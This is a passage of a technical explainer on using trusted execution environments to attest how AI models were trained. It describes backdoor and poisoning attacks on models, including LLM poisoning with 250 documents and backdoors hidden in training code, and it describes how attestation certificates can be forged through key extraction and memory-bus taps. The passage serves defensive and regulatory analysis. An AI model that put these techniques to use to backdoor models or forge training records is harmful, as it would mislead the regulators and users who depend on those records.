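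Attestation still restricts what B can do. B has to choose its poisoned data before it sees how the shared model develops, and it can't multiply the resulting model update by ten or use a higher learning rate. Whether these limits are enough depends on the attack. The traffic-sign backdoor described at the start needed only mislabelled images, although other participants' honest updates might weaken such a backdoor in joint training.

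Participants can also test one another's models instead of checking how they were trained. In CrowdGuard, a system that Guo and colleagues discuss, participants evaluate each other's models on their own data inside TEEs and vote on which ones look poisoned. This can catch a model that was trained correctly on bad data, which records of the training process can't. But it relies on the TEEs to keep the models secret from the participants who test them.

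### Robust aggregation

Robust aggregation replaces the ordinary average with a rule that limits the effect of extreme updates. The median takes the middle value for each weight. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Krum selects the single update closest to its neighbours.

Suppose four honest participants send changes of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for one weight, and an attacker sends 10. The ordinary average is 2.44. The trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest values, 0.4 and 10, and averages the rest, which gives 0.6. The trimmed mean stays between 0.5 and 0.6 whatever value the attacker sends.

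The rule works less well when honest participants have different kinds of data. If the fourth honest participant sends 3.0 instead of 0.7, the attacker can move the trimmed mean anywhere between 0.5 and about 1.37. A low value from the attacker also makes the rule drop the honest 3.0, so the model learns nothing from that participant's unusual cases.

Sentinel's designers compared several such rules under attack. The most successful was FLTrust, in which the server compares each update with one it computes from a small trusted dataset. With FLTrust, backdoors from diverted programs worked on 1.7% of triggered CIFAR-10 images when all participants had similar data, and on 28.3% when each participant had only half of the classes.

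Krum did worse than ordinary averaging in all eight backdoor tests, with success rates of 98% or more. The attacks were designed to defeat Krum, and because it adopts a single update, an attacker whose update it selects controls the whole round. (At least one of the paper's other figures looks wrong. Under an attack meant only to reduce accuracy, Krum supposedly reached 88.5% on CIFAR-10, while no other method exceeded 69%.)

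Robust aggregation requires the server to compare individual updates, which can reveal information about the participants' data. Many systems therefore combine encrypted or masked updates so that the server can recover only their sum, but this also hides outliers. A TEE can compare the individual updates without exposing them to the server's operator, and can attest that it applied the agreed rule. *Robust Blockchain-Based Federated Learning* (2025) does this with Krum, the trimmed mean and the median, using a blockchain whose programs run inside TEEs.

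In VerifiableFL, the verifier can confirm that the server ran the agreed aggregation rule, no matter how many participants are dishonest. But Guo and colleagues note that the rule protects the model only if most participants are honest. An attacker can undermine that majority by joining under many names and running the approved program on poisoned data under each one. None of the 13 systems Rizzini and colleagues surveyed fully solves this problem, so the organizers need another way to check who is joining, such as contracts between known institutions.

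## Attacks that a valid attestation does not reveal

A participant in joint training can commit to false data, run the approved program and get a genuine signature for every step. Similar attacks are possible when a single customer or developer controls the whole run. In both cases, the chip works as designed, and every hash matches because the attacker either interferes before hashing or changes something the hashes don't cover.

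### Data poisoned before the commitment

The data owner computes the dataset's root from their files. If somebody had already slipped harmful examples into those files, the root covers them too, and the certificate correctly shows that the model trained on this dataset. Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, proposed a similar commitment for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. He warns that it guarantees only which data the run used, and that someone still has to check the data for manipulation.

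The attacker only needs a way to get examples into the collection, not access to the training machines. Language models learn largely from text on the web, where anyone can publish. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on text that included a few poisoned documents, in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 documents did not reliably work.

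The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the attack didn't require more documents. The 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion word fragments in that model's training text, or 0.00016%. Producing gibberish is fairly harmless, and the result doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to plant a subtler behaviour.

A reviewer who reads a small random sample of the data would almost certainly miss the 250 documents. If an average document has 1,000 word fragments, the collection holds 260 million documents. A reviewer who reads 10,000 of them has about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250. For a 99.9% chance, the reviewer would have to read about 7 million.

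Automatic detection can cover the whole collection. Several methods cluster the examples, partly by how the network responds to them, and look for a suspicious cluster. Berghoff judged in 2020 that some of these methods worked well under certain conditions but weren't reliable against more sophisticated poisoning.

He also suggests starting the protection earlier, when a sensor records the data, and continuing it through selection and preparation. If every supplier signs its data and an attested program does the filtering, nobody can add examples in between undetected. This works for a carmaker's own camera images but helps less with web text, where the supplier may be the attacker.

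The commitment becomes useful once someone has identified a poisoned document. The data owner can use the Merkle tree to prove that the document was in the training set, which takes only 28 neighbouring hashes even for a set of 260 million documents. An investigator can then use the certificates to find every model trained on that dataset.

Starting weights need the same scrutiny as data. A customer who fine-tunes a downloaded model can get a valid certificate for the fine-tuning and still inherit a backdoor from the original model. The backdoor in the traffic-sign detector, for example, survived retraining on Swedish signs. A certificate for the original model's training would cover that earlier stage, but only if the developer issued one.

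### Approved code that contains a backdoor

A measurement matches the expected value whenever the expected program starts, even if its author hid malicious code in it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) demonstrated such an attack in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*. Their attacker changes only the part of the training code that computes the loss, and never sees the data or the finished model. The altered code creates examples containing a trigger in memory during training and trains the network to give the attacker's chosen answer to them. On ImageNet, the trigger could be as small as a single pixel.

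An attested run would show no sign of this attack. The files on disk match the dataset's root because the program adds the trigger after checking them. The hardware correctly executes the approved instructions, and the final weights are the program's output.

The harmful code may also come from a library that the developer never read. In March 2024, the engineer Andres Freund discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library that many Linux systems include. A maintainer had put it there after spending about two years gaining trust within the project. The attack targeted remote logins, not machine learning, but a training image contains a whole operating system and hundreds of such packages.

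A reproducible build links the measurement to particular source files. Without one, a reviewer might read harmless source code while the machine runs something else. In the XZ case, the hidden code was inserted by a build script that was in the release archives but not in the public source repository. Someone who built the library from the repository and compared the result with the released version would have seen a difference.

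However, if everyone builds from the same tampered archive, they all get the same backdoored program and the same measurement. A compromised shared compiler can cause the same problem. Reproducible builds therefore also require source review, and the build should accept only the exact versions that the reviewers read, identified by their hashes.

Code review is most important when the developer is the suspect, because the regulator then has to approve code that the suspect wrote. The regulator can make the review easier by asking for a small training program with few dependencies. Reviewers can then spend most of their time on the code that changes data, losses, gradients or weights.

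The program must also not load unreviewed code while it runs. The long-standing Python format for saved PyTorch models can contain commands that run when a program opens the file. A commitment to such a file keeps the commands from changing unnoticed but doesn't make them safe, so an attested program should use a format that can hold only numbers.

### Batch order and random seeds

An attacker can plant a backdoor through the order of the examples alone. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) also used the order to stop a network from learning. A single epoch in a hostile order sometimes undid the network's earlier progress.

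Berghoff's commitment includes the random seeds and a list of the examples in each batch. A verifier can use it to confirm that the run followed the recorded order, but not to learn why the trainer chose that order.

If the attested program shuffles the data, an attacker cannot use most harmful orders. A list of 50,000 images has 50,000! possible orders, a number with more than 213,000 digits. A 64-bit seed can select at most 2^64 of them (about 18 billion billion), so an order that an attacker constructs deliberately almost certainly matches no seed. The attacker can still search for the most harmful order among those the seeds produce.

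In the four-block example, the 24 possible orders lead to eight different final weights, from 2.9082 to 3.0028. An attacker who wants a weight above 3 needs one of the six orders that end with block 4. If the attacker chooses the seed, they can search for one that produces such an order. If the program draws the seed inside the TEE, the attacker's chance of success falls to one in four.

This protection depends on when the program draws the seed and how often:

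- The program has to draw the seed after the code, data and settings are fixed. Otherwise, the attacker can adapt the data to a known order.
- The random numbers must come from the processor or the verifier, because the host could supply numbers it has already tested.
- The operator must not be able to draw again by restarting the run. With four attempts in the example, the chance of a weight above 3 rises from 25% to 68%.

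The counters and logs described earlier can enforce the last condition within a run, but they don't stop a developer from completing several attested runs and publishing only one, unless each run must be registered before it starts. For a large model, the cost of training limits the number of attempts. The program should also include the seed in the certificate, so that a verifier can repeat the run or part of it.

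### Attacks through thread scheduling

Drawing the seed inside the TEE fixes the order only if the program always applies its updates in that order. Some programs leave the order to chance to save time. In asynchronous training, several threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) update a shared set of weights without waiting for one another. With W for the weights and α for the learning rate, as before, the next update is:

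W(t+1) = W(t) − α(r) · ∇L(W(s))

A thread may have read the learning rate at an earlier point r and the weights at an earlier point s. Normally the threads run at similar speeds, so r and s are close to t and the network still learns.

In an SGX enclave, the untrusted operating system decides when each thread runs. It can't read or change the thread's memory, but it can pause the thread and resume it much later. Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber and colleagues (2020), in *Game of Threads*, showed that these delays are enough to damage a model. They described this as the first case in which an enclave failed to protect the integrity of a class of bug-free programs.

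The simplest attack tested uses an outdated learning rate. The learning rate scales each update, and training programs usually lower it as the network improves. In the tests, it fell from 0.1 to 0.001, so a thread paused early and released at the end would apply an update 100 times as large as it should be.

In the one-weight model, suppose the weight is 3, the learning rate has fallen from 0.05 to 0.0005, and a thread processes the example (1, 4). The gradient is 2 × (3 − 4) × 1 = −2, so the weight should move to 3.001. If the thread uses the old rate, the weight moves to 3.1 instead. The gradient is correct for this example, but the step is 100 times too long.

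Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested the attacks on ResNet-18, an image classifier that reached over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A few outdated updates could lower its accuracy to that of an untrained network, or to some level in between.

A second attack pushes the model towards a label the attacker chooses. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common labels, so an average batch contains 10% of each, but the proportions vary by chance. Over 200 epochs with batches of 64 images, one or two batches should have that label on about 30% of their images. The attacker waits for such a batch, pauses the thread that holds it, and releases the thread after the learning rate has fallen.

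The table gives results for batches that an attacker could expect to find. A normal model assigns each label to about 10% of the test images. The last column shows how often the attacked model chose the target label, for three targets.

| Batch size | Target label's share of the batch | Paused threads | Images given the target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 20% | 4 | 11%, 17%, 17% |
| 64 | 30% | 2 | 33%, 26%, 37% |
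| 32 | 40% | 1 | 23%, 37%, 36% |

A third attack works even if every thread uses the current learning rate. The attacker has many threads compute gradients from the same old weights, using batches with a similar imbalance, and then releases them together. The updates are small but point in similar directions, so their effects add up. This attack needs far more threads than the other attacks, and tests of it used up to 1,000.

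To choose a batch, the attacker has to know which labels it contains. The PyTorch example program that the team attacked uses a constant seed, so anyone can work out every batch in advance. Drawing a secret seed inside the enclave prevents this, but if the labels are public, the operating system can still infer which labels a batch contains by watching which memory pages the enclave reads.

The team measured accuracy in ordinary PyTorch training outside SGX, where it made the harmful updates directly. A separate SGX prototype, which didn't train a real model, confirmed that an operating system could recognize a suitable batch and hold back its thread. The team tested the two parts of the attack separately, but did not test a complete attack on a model training inside an enclave.

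The certificate for such a run would be accurate, because the program, data, settings and even the seed are the approved ones, and the weights result from the updates the program made. However, the certificate does not record the timing of those updates.

Synchronous training, as in the data-parallel runs described earlier, avoids the problem. The program waits for every GPU's gradient before it updates the model, so pausing one GPU delays the run but doesn't change the result. GINN also avoids the problem, because its TEE applies the updates one at a time.

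This works only if the program waits at every step. Waiting only at the end of each epoch, or keeping the learning rate on a central server, stops the two attacks that use an old learning rate but not the one that uses old weights. Chiron, the early system for confidential training, is open to all three attacks because each worker enclave keeps its own learning rate. Some synchronous programs skip slow workers to save time, so an operator could influence the model by choosing which workers are slow.

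Robust aggregation isn't a dependable substitute, because the rules described in the previous section assume that most workers behave properly, and an operating system can pause any number of them.

### Floating-point settings changed on entry

A host can also affect the arithmetic inside an enclave. Processors keep some floating-point settings in control registers, including whether to round results up, down or to the nearest value. The x87 unit, an older part of Intel processors, also has a precision setting. These settings stay in force until a program changes them.

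An ordinary program calls an enclave much as it would call a function. The enclave's runtime, the library code that handles the call, is supposed to reset the registers before the protected program starts. *Faulty Point Unit* (Alder, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2022) examined seven SGX runtimes and found that four didn't reset the registers at all and one did so only partly. These five included runtimes from Intel, Microsoft and the security company Fortanix. The attacker didn't need control of the operating system, because any user who could call the enclave could change the register settings first.

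In one test, a network inside an enclave read 100 images of handwritten digits. The team had trained the network elsewhere and changed only the settings during its use:

| Arithmetic | Rounding chosen by the host | Digits read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Modern unit (SSE) | Any direction | 100 |
| x87, full precision | Any direction | 100 |
| x87, reduced precision | To nearest or up | 4 |
| x87, reduced precision | Down or towards zero | 8 |

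In the last case, the network read every image as a 2, and eight of them happened to be 2s.

The severe failures occurred only when the team told the compiler to use the x87 unit. Compilers for current 64-bit programs normally choose SSE, which has no precision setting to change. With SSE, the host could introduce only tiny errors, and the network still classified every digit correctly. But Alder and colleagues found that changing the rounding direction in SSE made several standard scientific programs fail their accuracy tests, so using SSE doesn't by itself make a program safe.

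The experiments did not include training. A fixed rounding direction might matter more in training, because rounding errors that normally cancel out would accumulate. For a weight of about 0.02 stored in 32 bits, rounding down instead of to the nearest value would lose about a billionth per update on average, or roughly 0.001 over a million updates. Later gradients would probably correct much of this drift. The attacker has only a few settings to choose from, and nobody has shown that they could plant a backdoor this way.

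The launch measurement doesn't reveal the attack because it covers the enclave's memory, not the registers at each later entry. The runtime can prevent the attack by restoring all of these registers to known values at every entry. Microsoft's and Fortanix's first fixes reset only the main control registers, so the host could still leave the x87 unit in a state that turned its results into "not a number", the marker for an undefined result. Both companies later adopted the full reset, as did Intel.

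Undefined results ("not a number", or NaN) are especially dangerous in a TEE that checks a GPU's work, because every ordinary comparison with NaN is false. A program that rejects a gradient only if the discrepancy exceeds the tolerance would accept a gradient whose discrepancy is NaN. It is safer to accept a gradient only if the discrepancy is a valid number within the tolerance.

The full reset is part of the runtime's code, so adding it changes the enclave's measurement. A verifier can therefore require a patched runtime by removing the measurements of older versions from the approved list. Confidential virtual machines are less exposed to this attack because the untrusted host doesn't call into them like a function and their own operating system manages the settings.

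### Compromise after launch

All the programs so far ran as written. But an attacker who takes over the program after launch can have the chip sign false hashes under the approved measurement. The attacker might take over the program by supplying a malformed image that makes the image-reading library write data to the wrong place in memory.

*GuaranTEE* (Morbitzer, Kopf and Zieris, 2022) proposes control-flow attestation, which checks the path a program takes through its code. A modified compiler divides the program into short blocks and makes it record when it enters and leaves each one. A second enclave compares these records with a map of permitted moves, which it learned from trial runs in a safe environment. If an attacker makes the program jump somewhere unexpected, the records won't match the map.

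The second enclave is separate so that an attacker who takes over the program can't change the verdict. The program sends its records in groups to save time and links them in a chain of hashes. It deletes the secret that started the chain right after using it, so the attacker can't rewrite earlier records.

The slowdown from GuaranTEE depends on how much the program computes. It raised the response time of a small service that signs health certificates by about 5%. It made ten computing benchmarks 225 times slower on average, and the one that trains a small neural network 192 times slower. GuaranTEE in its present form is therefore impractical for deep learning.

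Control-flow attestation would miss many causative attacks. An attacker who overwrites a label or the learning rate in memory changes the result without changing the program's path. GuaranTEE checks each step of that path separately, so an attacker can also combine permitted steps into a path that no honest run would take. The trial runs used to learn the permitted steps must also cover every legitimate path. Morbitzer and colleagues consider this realistic only for simple programs, and modern training frameworks are complex.

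Recording what enters the TEE is much cheaper. Huang, Kao and colleagues, in *EXIA*, a system they presented in 2026, start from the observation that memory attacks of this kind begin with an input the user didn't intend. EXIA adds every external input to a running hash before the program can use it:

H(i) = hash(H(i−1), input i)

The verifier computes the same chain from the inputs they expect and compares the final values. With the toy hash from the four-block example and a starting value of 0, the block hashes 11, 07, 15 and 36 produce the chain values 22, 80, 98 and 13. If the host swaps the second and third blocks, the chain ends in 17. An extra input would normally change the final value too. A Merkle tree protects the contents of a dataset, but this chain also covers the order in which the program receives the blocks and anything else the host sends, such as replies to requests for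 system services.

In the AMD version, the recorder runs at the highest privilege level inside the confidential virtual machine. The training program runs below it, and the virtual machine's operating system runs below both. Neither can alter the recorder, and the training program doesn't have to trust the operating system. The recorder copies each input to memory that the host can't reach, so the host can't change the input after the measurement.

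Huang and colleagues report that EXIA added 0.47% to the training time of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. For two small image classifiers, the overhead was between 0.4% and 5.9%, depending on the batch size.

The method requires a verifier who knows all the inputs. A customer who supplied the data knows them, as does anyone checking a run on a public dataset. A regulator who isn't allowed to see a developer's data can't compute the expected chain and would need someone else to compute it.

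A matching chain also doesn't show that the inputs were safe. If a poisoned dataset contains a file that exploits a flaw in the image reader, the file is an expected input and the final values still match. Huang and colleagues treat failures caused by expected inputs as a reliability problem, not a security problem. That is reasonable when the user trusts the data, but it leaves this kind of attack unaddressed when the data come from the open web.

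EXIA doesn't detect scheduling attacks either. It doesn't record ordinary interruptions, because its security argument relies on the assumption that a program returns to the same state after each one. That assumption holds for a program that performs its steps in a fixed order. In asynchronous training, however, other threads keep changing the shared weights while one thread is paused, and the input chain would still be the same as in an honest run.

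## The trust in the chip maker that remains

The attacks in the previous section corrupt a run on hardware that works as its maker intended. If the hardware fails, or someone copies its keys, a certificate can describe a run that never happened. The verifier has to trust the chip maker that the hardware works and that its keys are secret. Asad and colleagues write that SEV-SNP replaces trust in many parties with "concentrated trust in one".

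### What a verifier has to believe

The verifier relies on the chip maker (Intel or AMD for the processor, and NVIDIA for an attested GPU) in five ways:

| What the verifier has to believe | What can happen to a training certificate if it is false |
|---|---|
| The chip isolates the TEE as claimed | The operator changes weights or gradients during the run, and the chip still signs the certificate |
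| The maker created the keys in secret, and the chip keeps them secret | Whoever has a key can sign certificates for invented runs |
| The chip's firmware has no exploitable flaw | An attacker makes the chip sign false measurements, or takes its keys |
| The maker certifies only keys that belong to genuine chips | The holder of a wrongly issued certificate can forge reports without any chip |
| The maker revokes stolen keys, and verifiers check the list | Forged certificates keep passing after someone has discovered the theft |

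The isolation can fail without anyone opening the machine. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, a 2026 attack that would let a cloud company that controls a server's motherboard firmware read a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports. AMD's threat model treats that firmware as untrusted, so SEV-SNP should have prevented this.

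An earlier attack, CacheWarp, targeted integrity directly. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains that it let a malicious host roll back part of a virtual machine's state and corrupt it. In a training run, an operator might use such a flaw to undo chosen weight updates. The program would keep running, and the chip would sign a certificate for the result. AMD has issued an update against CacheWarp.

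A government could also order a chip maker to help with a forgery. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an employee of a company that builds on TEEs, discusses national security letters. In these letters, the US government demands records and forbids the recipient to reveal the demand. It issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. The employee suspects that Intel and AMD keep the root secrets of every processor they ship and might have to hand them over, but calls this speculative. US law limits these letters to certain kinds of customer record, so a demand for signing keys would probably need a different legal basis.

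AMD holds some attestation secrets. Each chip derives an attestation key for itself, but AMD also offers cloud companies a second kind of attestation key for their machines. According to AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023), the cloud company requests both the certificates and the secret material behind these keys from AMD's key service.

A government would need only a signing key to forge a training certificate, whereas reading a customer's data would take both the keys and access to the cloud company's systems. This matters if one country wants to check claims by another country's AI developers. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all US companies, so a foreign regulator who examines a US developer's certificate is relying on chip makers that answer to the same government as the developer.

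### How one stolen key forges a run

A verifier normally accepts a report from any genuine chip with approved firmware, so a forger needs the attestation key from only one such chip. Even if the TEE on that chip works perfectly, it cannot control what someone signs elsewhere with a copy of the key.

In the four-block example, an operator replaced the trained model with one whose weight was 2.5. The verifier noticed because the new file hashed to 82 and the certificate contained 66. With a stolen key, the operator can write a new certificate that keeps the expected hashes for the program, starting weight, dataset and settings, but gives 82 for the last checkpoint and the final weight.

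The operator then puts the certificate's hash in a report and signs the report with the stolen key. The signature chain leads back to the chip maker, and every value matches what the verifier expects, but the approved program never produced this model.

The other safeguards in the protocol don't expose the forgery. The forger receives the verifier's nonce before writing the report, so they can include it. They can sign false runtime records as easily as a false certificate. They can also submit the false hashes to a public log, but if the log's dates are reliable, they have to do so while the supposed run is under way. Someone could find the forgery from the records only by repeating some of the training steps and discovering that they don't lead from one checkpoint to the next.

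### Taps on the memory bus

In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks within weeks of one another. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module that can observe or redirect the traffic.

| Attack | Memory type | TEEs attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory while the machine runs |
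| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | A key for signing attestation reports, in under 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 (newer servers) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel attestation keys, in about 15 minutes, and keys of programs running under SEV-SNP |

Battering RAM threatens a training run in progress. AMD had added a start-up check to guard against an earlier attack of this kind, but Battering RAM redirects memory only after the check has finished. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a response to members of the same research group, AMD accepts that such an attack could compromise integrity as well as confidentiality.

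The WireTap researchers used a forged report to join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on SGX, and received the secret its encryption depends on. They recommended that such networks stop letting anyone with a valid report join as a trusted member.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the threat to current servers in *TEE.fail*. They put the cost of their equipment, much of it second-hand, at under $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for this kind of attack. Their Intel machines had all current updates and the highest trust status that Intel's attestation system gives.

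On each Intel server, an enclave holds a key that certifies the server's attestation keys for both SGX and TDX. Researchers extracted this key, which let them certify their own attestation keys and sign any report they liked, on any computer. In one demonstration, they forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed Intel's signature checks at the highest trust status.

The team also ran GPU work outside any TEE and passed NVIDIA's attestation. They could present a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own, so they didn't need to extract a key from a GPU. The program's check that the report comes from its own GPU didn't prevent this, because a verifier learns of that check only from the processor's report, which the team could forge.

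The result for AMD was narrower. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys that a program kept in the memory of a confidential virtual machine, but not AMD's own attestation key, which belongs to the separate security processor. The training program described earlier also keeps the key for its checkpoint tags in the virtual machine's memory, so an operator who extracted it could edit a checkpoint, restart the run and obtain a genuine certificate for a tampered model, unless linked runtime records exposed the change.

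These attacks work because server processors encrypt memory deterministically. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognize repeated values without decrypting them. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers didn't have this weakness and protected memory against replay, but it supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. Intel dropped these protections on servers to support up to a terabyte.

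### The root secret of AMD's Milan processors

In May 2026, Shen and Qin published an attack that uses only software to extract the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The attacker needs full control of the host's software and the ability to replace the firmware stored on the motherboard, which server owners can do through a remote management interface. Cloud operators have both, and SEV-SNP is supposed to protect against attackers with this access.

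AMD designed its attestation keys to survive flaws in old firmware. Each chip has a root secret R in its fuses. At start-up, permanent code in the chip hashes R repeatedly to make a secret for the installed firmware version. In simplified form, the secret for version v is:

secret(v) = hash^(255 − v)(R)

The exponent is the number of times the code applies the hash function. Version 10 gets the result of 245 hashes, and version 11 gets the result of 244. An attacker who breaks version 11 can hash its secret once more to get the one for version 10. An attacker who breaks version 10 can't work out the secret for version 11, because nobody can run the hash function backwards. A verifier who requires version 11 should therefore be safe from flaws in version 10. (The real scheme applies this method to three layers of firmware and processor code, each with its own version number.)

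Anyone who has R can compute the secret for every version, including versions that AMD hasn't released yet. A Milan owner could therefore take the secret once and sign reports that show the newest firmware. The verifier's minimum version, one of the checks in the launch protocol, would then give no protection. In 2021, other researchers obtained such secrets from the first three generations of this AMD processor design by disturbing the chip's power supply, but this usually required opening the server.

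AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the first part of the attack as a legacy attack that the company mitigated in 2021 and that isn't possible on modern firmware. AMD told Shen and Qin in April 2026 that it saw no need to act on the second part, the extraction itself, because an attacker would first have to exploit the older flaw.

This reply is inadequate for attestation because the attacker owns or controls the server and can install the old firmware. AMD can't repair the permanent start-up code in chips it has already sold. Updating honest servers protects them from outsiders who want to run unauthorized firmware, but it doesn't stop a dishonest owner from extracting the root secret from their own server.

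### How the chip makers treat physical attacks

AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope, according to its reply, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel took the same position and said an update can't repair the memory encryption in existing chips. Chutes' *I built an open source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute* reports that NVIDIA likewise excludes physical taps on the connections between GPUs. AMD's *SNPeek* bulletin also excludes known software side channels from scope.

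AMD sometimes fixes faults that it considers out of scope. In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) described a way for someone with physical access to run their own code on the security processor. The company called the attack outside its threat model but had already released fixes for four series of EPYC processors. A firmware update could correct that fault, but better memory encryption would require new chips.

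Customers may not know about these exclusions. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that more than a dozen organizations gave confusing, misleading or false assurances about TEEs. It also quotes Moore, a security expert, who was surprised that Intel and AMD had declared physical access out of scope "when it's the entire point".

### The exclusion in three situations

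A customer who rents cloud servers has to trust the cloud company with the hardware, which is fairly reasonable if the company is large. Google's data centres, for example, have armed guards, biometric checks, constant surveillance and six layers of access control. An attacker would have to bring in equipment, fit it to a running server and take the results away, and several people would probably notice.

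The guards can protect only the machines inside the data centre. An intruder could buy a server, extract its key, and take over the cloud's management software. They could then run the customer's job on an unprotected machine in the cloud and present a report signed with the extracted key. The signatures would be valid, so the customer would have no reason to suspect anything. According to the forum post, a report from a confidential virtual machine at Google carries no signature from Google, so a customer can't tell whether the machine is in Google's data centre.

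When several parties train a model together, each usually houses its own TEE, and the others rely on that TEE to keep it honest. A participant that wants to cheat can physically attack the server in its own building, and a single extracted key lets it sign false records for every round. Because vendors exclude physical attacks from what their TEEs defend against, attested joint training loses much of the protection it is supposed to give. Participants could regain some of it by training in a cloud that none of them controls, but their data would then leave their premises.

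The exclusion of physical attacks is weakest when a developer certifies its own training run, because the developer has both physical access to the hardware and a motive to misreport the run. It doesn't need to touch the machines in its training cluster. It can buy one more server of an approved type, extract the key in a private laboratory and sign whatever certificate the regulator expects. The equipment for extracting the key costs less than $1,000, which is negligible next to the cost of training a large model.

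A certificate from the developer still has some value. Li, who proposes that researchers attest the analysis behind their papers, argues that attestation should be compared with existing checks rather than with perfection. Without attestation, a developer can publish a vague or inaccurate description of its data at little risk. To forge a certificate, several employees would have to extract a key and invent a consistent set of records. If one of them revealed the forgery, the developer would find it hard to pass it off as a mistake. But Li also assumes that attacking the hardware is far beyond the abilities of the typical academic fraudster, and a regulator can't assume it is beyond those of a large AI company.

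### Updates, new keys and revocation

Firmware updates work well when the flaw is in the firmware or in the microcode, the updatable code that controls how the processor carries out instructions. One flaw in AMD's processors let a local administrator load malicious microcode, and AMD released updates to fix it. A program in a confidential virtual machine can confirm from the attestation report that the server has the fix, and the verifier can refuse older versions.

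An update can't repair deterministic memory encryption, and renewing a key on the same hardware only helps until someone extracts the new one. On Milan, a firmware update doesn't stop a forger who has the root secret, because the forger can derive every future key from it.

A stolen key can be revoked only if someone knows about the theft. Researchers report the keys they extract, but a developer that takes a key from its own server won't. A chip maker might notice if it saw the same chip attesting in two distant places at once, but a forger can avoid this by leaving the real server switched off. A verifier who checks stored certificates also may not send the chip maker anything that would reveal a pattern.

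When a flaw is found in a generation of processors, a verifier can reject the whole generation. AMD uses a separate root key for each product, so the verifier can stop accepting reports that trace back to the root key for Milan processors and still accept reports from newer ones. This also invalidates every certificate that a Milan server produced honestly.

Old certificates are a particular problem for a regulator. Suppose a developer finishes a run in 2026 and a thief extracts the server's key in 2028. The thief can sign a certificate dated 2026, because the chip's signature doesn't prove when it was made. If the chip maker then revokes the key, the regulator can no longer rely on it to verify either the forged certificate or the genuine one. If a public log shows that the genuine certificate existed in 2026, before the theft, the regulator can continue to accept it. However, the log can't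 show whether the developer had already extracted the key from its own server by then.

### Evidence from two vendors' chips

Li suggests supporting both Intel and AMD, so that a failure at one company doesn't cause the whole system to fail. The effect depends on whether the verifier accepts either vendor's evidence or requires both.

Suppose a forger has a 10% chance of obtaining a usable Intel key and an independent 10% chance of obtaining a usable AMD key. If the verifier accepts either kind of certificate, the forger needs only one key and has a 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, chance of success. If the verifier requires both, the chance is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Accepting either vendor keeps certificates available after one vendor fails, but it makes forgery easier until the verifier learns of the failure.

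The chances of Intel's and AMD's chips being compromised aren't independent. Both companies use deterministic memory encryption, exclude physical attacks from their threat models, and are subject to US law. Someone who learns to attack one vendor's chips also learns much of what they need to attack the other's. The two sets of evidence would probably also depend on the same NVIDIA GPUs.

Requiring attestations from both Intel and AMD processors would double the cost of training. The developer would have to train the model once on Intel servers and once on AMD servers and obtain the same final hash, which is possible only if the training software gives identical results every time. A forger with only an Intel key would then fail, because an honest AMD run wouldn't produce the tampered weights.

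The double run is more convincing if different organizations operate the two sets of machines. According to the forum post, integrity improves as more operators repeat the same work, because one honest operator is enough to reveal a discrepancy. Each extra operator also weakens secrecy, because it is another party that could leak the data.

### Proof of where a machine stands

An attestation report describes the program and the processor, but not who has physical control of the machine. Chuang and colleagues recommend that the verifier either check that the TEE is in a trusted cloud or accept only a list of individual processors known to be in secure places. With such a list, a key from a server in somebody's laboratory is useless, because that processor isn't on it.

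Several ways to provide this evidence are in development or partial use:

- Intel has published the Platform Ownership Endorsement, a format in which a hosting company signs a statement that it controls a particular machine. When the forum post appeared, Intel hadn't released the necessary tools, and AMD had announced no equivalent.
- AMD's attestation keys for cloud companies can link a report to the company that requested the key. The chip's own attestation key protects the delivery of these keys, so they are no safer than the chip itself.
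- In the Proof of Cloud project, people check in person that a processor is in a provider's data centre. Each processor needs its own check, which would be slow for a large cluster, and outsiders couldn't yet search the project's register.

Meta told Wombatech's reporter that extra protections in its WhatsApp system would stop a TEE.fail attacker from impersonating its servers. Meta didn't dispute that the attack could still take secrets from an AMD TEE, so location evidence doesn't protect a machine the attacker can reach.

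A regulator needs an ownership endorsement signed by an independent host or an inspector. If a developer trains in its own data centre and signs the endorsement itself, the endorsement only confirms that the party under investigation has the machine.

Li's proposal recommends that authors use a commercial cloud instead of their own computers, because an author who controls the hardware and firmware might manipulate them. The cloud company has a commercial interest in keeping its hardware sound. This works less well for AI developers, since some of the largest, such as Google, are cloud companies themselves. PAL*M, the 2026 system for attesting language models, is closer to what a regulator would need, but its security proof excludes physical attacks, so its users must decide who should have custody of the hardware.

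### Guarding a developer's own data centre

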